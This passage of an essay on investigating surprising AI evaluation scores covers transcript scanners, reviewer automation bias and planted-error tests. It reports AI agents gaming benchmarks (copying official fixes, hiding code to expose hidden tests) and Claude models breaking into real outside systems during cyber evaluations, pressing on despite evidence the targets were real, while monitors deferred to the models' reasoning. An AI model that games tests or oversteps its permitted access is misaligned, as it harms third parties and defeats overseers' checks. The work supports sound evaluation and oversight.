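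| Unclear answer format | GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Guessing | GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Broken tools | GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The F1 score is convenient for comparing scanners, but two scanners with the same score can differ in ways that matter in an investigation. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet both score 0.50 on access to the answer, but GPT-5.4 finds 70% of the cases and most of its flags are wrong, while Sonnet finds only 42% with fewer false alarms. If people will check the flags anyway, GPT-5.4 is the better choice. Counting a flag from either model raised sensitivity to 0.61 for unclear formats and 0.75 for access to the answer, but also produced more false alarms.

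Many false alarms arose because the scanners lacked information about what the benchmark's designers intended. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves out software packages that the agent has to install, and scanners reported the missing packages as broken tools. Scanners also flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript for access to forbidden information, although finding hidden information is part of the task. A reviewer who removed every flagged task would have discarded much of a sound benchmark.

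People can often confirm a finding quickly when the scanner cites its evidence. In one SWE-bench Verified transcript, GPT-5.4 cited the message where the agent opened the official fix in the project's history and the later message where the agent wrote the same fix, including the explanatory comments. Other cases remain uncertain even after human review. One agent passed a CVE-Bench task using a secret key that it had apparently memorized in training. Because the key was public, the human grader and both scanners rated this as only a potential fault.

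### Whether automated reading moves the problem up a level

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a language model can be a poor agent and still a competent reader, because looking for one kind of behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. This is their reply to the objection that using language models to check scores from other language models replaces one unreliable automated score with another, so each checker would need its own checker. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is cheaper than doing more runs and tells the evaluator more.

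The evidence only partly supports this reply. Scanners for broken tools did badly even though they only had to read, because it was hard to know what the designers had intended. Agreement between models doesn't prove that a verdict is correct either. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that had the chance to take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judge models agreed on 93.6% of runs. The researchers compared some of the verdicts, mostly on hard cases, with human labels. Where the two judges agreed, they matched the human label in only 18 of 23 cases. The error rate for ordinary runs is probably lower, but hard cases are often the ones an investigation has to decide.

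The regress of models checking models stops when a person can check the claim directly. If a scanner reports that "the agent copied the repair in message 86", a competent reader can confirm this by reading the transcript, without trusting the scanner. The objection that scanners also need checking is much stronger when evaluators report the number of flags as a result without checking them. Scanners can also miss problems, so people still have to read a random sample of unflagged transcripts.

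### Rescoring, and when to report no single figure

Once the reviewer has confirmed a fault, the correction depends on what went wrong. If the grader rejected a right answer, the reviewer can change the mark. If nobody could have completed the task, the reviewer should remove it from the total. Cheating is harder to deal with. CAISI suggests discarding the affected attempts when cheating is rare and automatically marking them as failures when it is common.

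The choice matters little when few attempts are affected. o4-mini passed five tasks, or 1% of SWE-bench Verified, by writing code to fit the tests. Counting them as failures would lower its score by one percentage point.

METR (2026) had a much harder case in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

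| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these estimates can be taken as the corrected score. Counting a cheated attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which nobody knows. Counting it as a success gives the model the same credit for finding the answer as for working it out. Discarding the cheated attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

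METR published all three estimates and said that it did not consider any of them a robust measurement. This was more useful than choosing one, because the estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, mostly due to a rule about cheating. An average would have no clear meaning, and someone who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate, which came from the standard method, might have assumed it was as reliable as METR's earlier results.

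METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI had supplied those benchmark scores and had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

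When a correction produces a usable score, evaluators should publish the original beside it. Otherwise people who remember the old score may mistake the correction for progress. Evaluators should also say whether they corrected every system or only one. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard has a note that Opus 4.5's improvement came from a new scaffold and manual corrections to the grading, so readers can tell that its 95% is not directly comparable with scores from the old scaffold and grader.

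### When to stop

An investigation can stop when no remaining explanation is likely to change the decision. Kapoor's team never established why Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 so much. The team could declare the benchmark solved without knowing this, but a company choosing a scaffold for another model would need to know, because Claude Code made Opus 4.1 perform worse.

A reviewer should not stop investigating just because the score has moved back into its expected range. If the CORE-Bench team had expected about 80%, it might have accepted the 78% and missed the grading errors. The reviewer should list the checks at the start and complete them whichever way the score moves. For a high score, the list should include possible reasons the true figure is even higher, and for a low score, possible reasons it is even lower.

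The cost rule for reviews also applies to each extra week of work, so a reviewer may have to stop before fully explaining a surprising score. The organisation can then act on the score only if all the remaining explanations would lead to the same decision. If they would lead to different decisions, or if the deadline passes first, the organisation should withhold the score and record which explanations the reviewer has ruled out, so the next reviewer can start from there.

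## Making expert review catch errors

The cost examples assumed that an expert who reviews a faulty score finds the fault 80% of the time. Experiments with planted errors suggest the rate is often much lower, even when the reviewer has the evidence available.

### Experts with a wrong answer in front of them

In a 2026 experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist said which of the student's five answers were correct. For about half the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI system had, then asked for their own mark. The table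 shows how far these marks were from the fair one, on average:

| Mark of 5 | Label: colleague | Label: AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjustment for differences between teachers. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks, though this estimate is imprecise.

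The label was only part of the problem. The score of 5 the teachers saw was three points off, and their own marks were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off, although anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. Every group saw a score before marking, so the experiment can't show how much of their error the 5 caused.

On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5), yet they corrected less of a harsh grading error when they thought AI had made it. These averages don't show whether the most sceptical teachers did better than the rest. The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people read strictness as competence. If so, reviewers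 may be too ready to trust a test that rejects a correct solution.

Training in AI is not enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations had no deliberate errors scored 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

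About 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician. Only half the cases had flawed advice, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong automated suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

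*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to reviewing an AI agent's work. In it, 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automated checks missed. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they resolved the defect in only 28 of 71 such tasks (39%). Beginners resolved it 17% of the time and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

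Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, so an organisation learns little by asking reviewers whether they are sure. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a slightly better guide, at 4.1 out of 5 when they caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect, though some of that time must have been spent repairing it.

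*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) separates two forms of the bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without consulting evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the system anyway. A programmer who runs a few generic checks and stops shows the weak form, and more time or a better checklist may help. A teacher who has read the list of correct answers and still gives a mark near 5 is closer to the strong form, and more evidence may not help.

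### Judging before seeing the score

One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own verdict first. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group recorded a choice, saw an AI recommendation and then made a final choice. A second group saw the recommendation before choosing anything, and a third worked without AI. Half the recommendations agreed with a panel of experts, and half contained a deliberate error. An answer counted as correct if both the plan and the reason matched the experts':

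| Recommendation | Correct, judging first | Correct, seeing the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Sound | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was misleading, trainees who judged first did about as well as those without AI, so the method seems to have prevented most of the harm. They still did better than those without AI when the advice was sound. The difference between 65.2% and 66.2% could easily be chance, but the confidence interval includes a loss of about ten points. Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the trainees were not yet experts, so a test with experienced reviewers would be useful.

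Hiding only the source of a score helps less than hiding the score too. In the Greek experiment, hiding the source would have removed the extra 0.3 points for harsh marks but left the rest of the gap. The fact-checking experiment suggests that hiding the score as well reduces accuracy only slightly.

An evaluation team can give the reviewer the transcript, the instructions and the rubric, and reveal the grader's decision only after the reviewer has written down a verdict with reasons. A reviewer who receives only cases with surprising scores will still know that someone suspects a fault, so the team can mix in cases from the random sample of normal-looking scores.

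Sometimes people need to see the advice, as when doctors use it to make a diagnosis. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a pair of warnings with 72 doctors with AI training. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other showed an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three language models. Doctors who saw both warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

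However, the traffic light is itself an automated score. If all three models make the same mistake, it will show green for a wrong diagnosis and may make the doctor less careful.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can plant faults in the work under review to find out how many its reviewers miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites two US precedents. Airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results the regulator withholds from them.

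AI developers have started to test their monitors this way. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, planted failures in real agents' records to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated reviewers would miss. Apollo knows of no published test of the people who check what those reviewers flag. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

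Pistillo and colleagues recommend counting the planted faults that get past both the monitor and the reviewers. If a monitor flags 80% of faults and reviewers recognise 60% of those, the two together catch 48%. Testing the reviewers on flagged cases alone would give 60%, because it leaves out the faults the monitor missed.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), which is about checking AI judgement in science, describes a useful way to test reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy of the work and makes one known change in another copy. For a benchmark, the tester could take a verified transcript and reverse the grader's mark, or insert a step in which the agent copies the answer. The original and the altered version should go to different reviewers, to show whether they object to sound work as well as whether they miss faults.

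The planted faults should include omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, and all of them together found 93. In all seven errors that they missed, Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may well have the same difficulty, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to look at. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent might be an instruction that the agent never received.

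Tests that use planted errors may overstate how many real faults reviewers catch, as they may for monitors, and people behave differently when they suspect a test. The organisation should keep a list of the errors it plants so that no altered case is counted in a published score.

### Two reviewers and a rule for disagreement

A second reviewer can catch faults that the first one missed, but the benefit depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose each reviewer finds 60% of faults and wrongly overturns 5% of sound scores, and that their mistakes are independent. The table applies five rules to 1,000 scores, of which 100 are faulty. The last rule assumes that a third person, who only checks the specific fault a reviewer has named, confirms 95% of the real ones and 10% of the mistaken ones:

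| Rule for overturning a score | Faulty scores caught | Sound scores overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 | 45 |
| Either of two reviewers is enough | 84 | 88 |
| Both must agree | 36 | 2 |
| A third reviewer breaks ties | 65 | 7 |
| Either is enough, if a third person confirms the named fault | 80 | 9 |

The last rule works well because confirming a named fault is usually much easier than finding it, as with a scanner's flags. A tie-breaking vote loses this advantage because a reviewer who missed the fault can help outvote the one who found it. The confirmation rates are assumptions, though, so an organisation should measure its own.

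Reviewers' mistakes are also seldom independent, because some faults are hard for everyone. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who resolved a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks. Suppose a reviewer has an 8% chance of finding each fault in one half of the faults and a 75% chance in the other half. One reviewer then finds about 42% of all faults on average. Two reviewers would find 66% if their mistakes were independent, but here they find only 55%, because the second mostly finds the same easy faults. A second reviewer with different expertise should help more than one with the same expertise as the first.

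Even careful readers disagree about what counts as a fault. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two people sorted 35 records of agents repairing code into real failures, partial failures and false alarms. They agreed on 28, which gives a kappa of about 0.63. In three of the other seven, one saw a real failure and the other a false alarm. When an unclear rubric causes the disagreement, a third opinion settles only that case, so someone should also rewrite the rubric.

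### Time, context and authority

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only an agent's final output does not reliably catch its errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. That requires far more reading than most organisations can manage. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, after AI systems have filtered and summarised the flags. Reviewers who rely on a summary can't notice what it leaves out, so they need the full transcript and enough time to read it.

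Reviewers also lose concentration. In the coding experiment, people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only an indication. If this pattern holds more widely, a reviewer who has just read several sound transcripts is less likely to spot a fault in the next one. Short sessions and regular planted errors might help.

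Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors people make under an impossible workload can fall outside automation bias. An organisation that gives a reviewer ten minutes for a three-hour transcript should change the schedule before it pays for training in critical thinking.

The reviewer needs the authority to overturn the score, and whoever approves the final decision has to use their own judgement. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. They suggest planting flawed proposals among those sent to managers for approval and reporting how many the managers reject. If managers approve most of the flawed proposals, their approval offers little protection.

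### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

Many laws and policies require a person to oversee an algorithm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 of them and argues that they assume, without examining it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Where people can't, the requirement may do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person has the last word, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when it goes wrong. Green proposes making institutions responsible instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and the public would get to review and approve that case before the algorithm was used.

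Oversight may fail because nobody has organised it properly. *Known Good, Known Bad* argues that a defined procedure makes oversight useful, and Yan found that changing only the order of the steps can make a difference. Some people also use information the software lacks, as the minority of bail judges who beat the algorithm seem to have done.

The evidence against human overseers may not apply to real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical studies use controlled and mostly artificial tests. Reviewers may do better in their own jobs, where they know the material and can ask colleagues, or worse, because faults are rarer and there is more to read.

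These replies show that human oversight can work, but they don't justify assuming that it does. Green's objection still applies to a rule that only requires a person to approve each decision. Also requiring the organisation to measure how many errors that person catches largely answers the objection, because the measurements provide the evidence that Green wants.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers only part of what reviewers need to catch errors. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (automation bias), and disregard or reverse that output. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face to a database, two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article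 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The article does not say what share of errors overseers must catch. Awareness is a low standard, because the doctors in Pakistan had learned about the weaknesses of language models and still did worse when given flawed advice.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment delayed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses, such as hiring and marking students' work, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A benchmark that a company uses to compare coding agents is not normally a high-risk system, so most of the reviews discussed here remain voluntary.

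### Estimating *d* and *f*

The cost rule depends on two figures about reviewers: *d*, the chance that a review finds a fault, and *f*, the chance that it overturns a sound score. Published experiments are a rough guide at best, and few report both figures, but Yan's does. Misleading advice in that experiment can stand for a faulty score. Having trainees make their own judgment before seeing the advice raised *d* from 37% to 54%. They departed from sound advice about a third of the time in either order, so *f* hardly changed. If accepting a faulty score and overturning a sound one are equally harmful, and reviews are free, such reviewers do more good than harm only when the chance of a fault is above 39% if they judge first, or 48% if they see the advice first.

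These figures for *d* count only fully correct answers. When the advice was misleading, 74% of the trainees' answers departed from it at least in part if they judged first, and 53% if they didn't, but some of these trainees gave a different wrong answer. The lower figures, for fully correct answers, apply if the reviewer has to supply a corrected score, and the higher ones apply if the organisation would just withhold a doubtful score, because the reviewer then only has to notice that something is wrong.

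An organisation can measure both rates with planted cases. Suppose it slips 40 altered transcripts and 40 verified ones into its reviewers' normal work:

| Cases | Result | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 with a planted fault | Reviewers find 24 | *d* = 60% | 45% to 74% |
| 40 verified as sound | Reviewers overturn 2 | *f* = 5% | 1% to 17% |

When a reviewer overturns a verified case, someone should read the reviewer's reasons before counting the reversal as a mistake, because the reviewer may have found a fault that everyone else missed.

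Records of real faults provide a second estimate of *d*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track the faults in AI-generated work, when each one was found, and whether and how a person had reviewed the work. If reviewers found 12 faults and another 6 turned up later in work they had approved, *d* is at most about 67%, and probably lower because some faults are never found.

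Even a rough estimate of *d* is enough to decide whether to review a surprising score. If a review costs $6,000, the chance of a fault is 62.5%, *f* is 5% and *M* equals *L*, a review is worth its cost when the loss is above about $17,000. This break-even point only ranges from $14,000 to $23,000 across the confidence interval for *d*.

By the same estimates, normal-looking scores are better left unreviewed. Among the 952 such scores in the Bayes example, reviewers who correct 60% of faulty scores (*d*) and wrongly overturn 5% of sound ones (*f*) would correct 42 scores and spoil 44. If *f* were slightly lower, they would correct more scores than they spoiled, but 40 verified cases are too few to distinguish an *f* of 3% from one of 7%, and even 400 would leave a margin of error of about two percentage points either way.

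Lowering *f* is easier than measuring it this precisely. If a second person has to confirm each named fault, with the same confirmation rates as before, *d* falls to 57% and *f* to 0.5%. Reviewers would then correct about 40 of the faulty scores and wrongly overturn about 4 sound ones. Ignoring confirmation costs, reviewing a normal-looking score would be worthwhile if the loss exceeded about $161,000.

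## What followed when unexpected outputs were not investigated

The cost rule for reviews depends on *L*, the loss from acting on a faulty score, which most organisations have to guess. Four well-documented cases show what such losses consist of and how they grow while nobody investigates. Two come from Anthropic's operations in 2025 and 2026. The other two, from the British Post Office and the state of Michigan, are older and did far more damage.

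### Claude models on the open internet

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can break into computers by giving them puzzles like those in Cybench, set in a fictional company's network. Some of these puzzles ran on systems built by Irregular, a company that makes security evaluations for AI developers. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but they did have it because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

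Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. In four, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address happened to match the fictional target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. In the sixth, an unreleased research model entered the third organisation's systems and stopped when it concluded they were real.

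The transcripts contained plenty of evidence. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the target was a real system. Network records would have given an even clearer signal, because a machine that is supposed to be sealed off should make no outside connections, so even one is surprising.

Both companies could have seen this, and Anthropic acknowledges that either could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

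A small random sample would probably have missed these incidents. Anthropic finally searched 141,006 runs and found six that were involved. A random 1% of those runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts. To find something this rare, an organisation has to search every record for a specific sign of it.

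Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives another reason why nobody noticed. Models in these tests are supposed to behave like attackers, so most monitoring software also flags their legitimate actions. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A monitor for suspicious behaviour would therefore have struggled to detect them, but a check for outside connections does not depend on whether behaviour looks suspicious. It requires only a list of which tests should be sealed, since Irregular gives some tests internet access on purpose.

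Anthropic searched its own transcripts only after OpenAI reported on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it went unnoticed for three months even though a search could find it in a day. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not detected the activity.

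In a letter of 2 September, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) called Anthropic's answers to his earlier questions insufficient. The company had not released the logs or answered his question about whether anyone had collected the network records or was responsible for reviewing them. Casar also argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. It is hard to prove that they never would have, but the dates support him, because Anthropic started looking only after reading about someone else's failure.

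### What the first search missed

Anthropic's search was quick but incomplete. In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic said it had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and that they had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling files for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The runs contained a fourth incident, unnoticed for about seven months, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered a third party's system in January.

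SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in the January run, the model accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to end the task before turning to outside systems. These attempts were an unusual warning sign. An alert for agents that repeatedly try to quit would be easy to write, and someone who read the transcript at that point could have stopped the run before it did any harm.

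Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four known incidents are too few to show reliably how many the search misses. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, would find all four 6% of the time. With an 80% chance, it would find all four 41% of the time.

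The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, where a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. It had based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they often described the internet as a simulation. Staff later reran the models from different points in the transcripts and altered the evidence. Mythos 5 continued even when the changes made it clearer that its targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

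In July Anthropic had also been somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped by itself. When staff reran that model from earlier points, it continued the attack most of the time, so the stop in the original run may just have been luck.

The September assessment includes a test of whether Anthropic's existing monitors would have caught the three incidents disclosed in July. One is the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks each action before it happens. The other reads transcripts afterwards:

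| Model | Share of actions that the auto-mode classifier would have blocked | Whether the offline monitor would have flagged the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes |
| Research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model described the harm it had caused |

The offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A monitor that sees a model's explanations can repeat the model's mistake, much as a person may defer to a score. Reading the actions before seeing the explanations would be like judging a case before seeing its score.

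Other classifiers, which block cyber-attacks in Anthropic's public products, would have stopped all three incidents. But they are triggered by the exercise's instructions, within the first 7,000 tokens, so they would also have stopped every legitimate test of this kind.

### Safety tests that gave no warning

Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. The company had never tested a security exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted scope. A model can do well on every alignment test and still behave badly in a situation the tests don't cover.

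Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first included some early training exercises designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The second left them out because staff were unsure of their quality and suspected that they made the model lazy. Anthropic released the second version. It had scored slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the drop was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable.

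Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably too high, because the software that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, but the gap between the models is still much larger than the original evaluations suggested. Anthropic had little reason to treat the original drop as evidence that the two versions were equally safe, though it could reasonably have called the drop too small to prove anything.

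Anthropic has since changed how it runs these tests. A real-time classifier now blocks attempts to probe or leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asks outside evaluators to cut off internet access by default, check that it is off before every evaluation, and confirm that each puzzle has a solution. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Checking that internet access is off is the most valuable of these changes because it tests the assumption that failed and does not depend on interpreting the model's behaviour. The incidents also led the company to pause its cyber evaluations and delayed some higher-risk training by several weeks.

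METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Two other METR reports on the company are easy to mistake for the result of the investigation into the incidents. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions. The second, dated 5 November, covers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that this report is separate from the investigation.

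The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published findings on Mythos 5 from outside Anthropic, but they concern a different incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. This time the internet access was deliberate. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, AISI found that the model continued even after researchers repeatedly told it that its targets were real people unrelated to the test. This weakens the July explanation, which mainly blamed a misleading prompt. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it was investigating its own evaluation.

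### Safety classifiers that left no record

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published on 14 August 2026, disclosed a monitoring failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. During that period, the classifiers did not work on the platforms used by contractors whom Anthropic employs through outside vendors to rate its models' answers and look for weaknesses.

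The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging. When a classifier detected something dangerous, the conversation continued and nobody received a report. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Vendors had vetted them, often without screening that could have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

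The only sign of the fault was the lack of flags, which should have looked odd because some contractors had the job of trying to get dangerous answers out of the models. When Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent in those eleven months, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or more than 100 a month. The original classifiers would have flagged a different number, but it is very unlikely to have been zero. Checking the number of flags against an expected minimum would probably have exposed the fault within weeks.

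Nobody set such a limit because nobody had thought of the platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, left them out. Anthropic itself found the fault later.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. Of the 1,197 flagged transcripts, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found a handful of conversations with both harmless and harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

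This conclusion depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Planted examples would be a more practical test than a random sample. Reviewers who recognise 80% of dangerous conversations would have to read about 3,700 clean transcripts to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, and even that rate would mean a very large number of dangerous conversations.

The failure also made a published safety rating wrong. Anthropic had described the risk from its models in February as very low, but now says it was low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new rating for chemical and biological weapons as "low but not negligible". Anthropic also now thinks it more likely that similar problems exist elsewhere.

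In another failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had not released to the public, outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of the access only after several weeks, when an outsider tipped it off, and then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

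In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu built and ran. Self-employed subpostmasters managed most branches, and when a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the subpostmaster had to account for the difference. Their contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as such losses. It demanded repayment and prosecuted hundreds of people for theft or false accounting.

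Warnings reached the Post Office and Fujitsu from the start. Subpostmasters called the helpline about shortfalls they could not explain, and many later told the public inquiry that staff had assured them nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in the Horizon software. In 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that had produced wrong balances in about 60 branches. According to the meeting notes, they were concerned that branches might lose confidence in Horizon if they learned of the fault, and that it might affect current legal cases.

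The Post Office had reasons not to look further. If Horizon could create false shortfalls, the Post Office might have to repay money and reopen convictions. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer, whose expert evidence it had relied on in court, had not disclosed faults he knew about. People who had already been convicted did not learn of this advice until their appeals in 2020.

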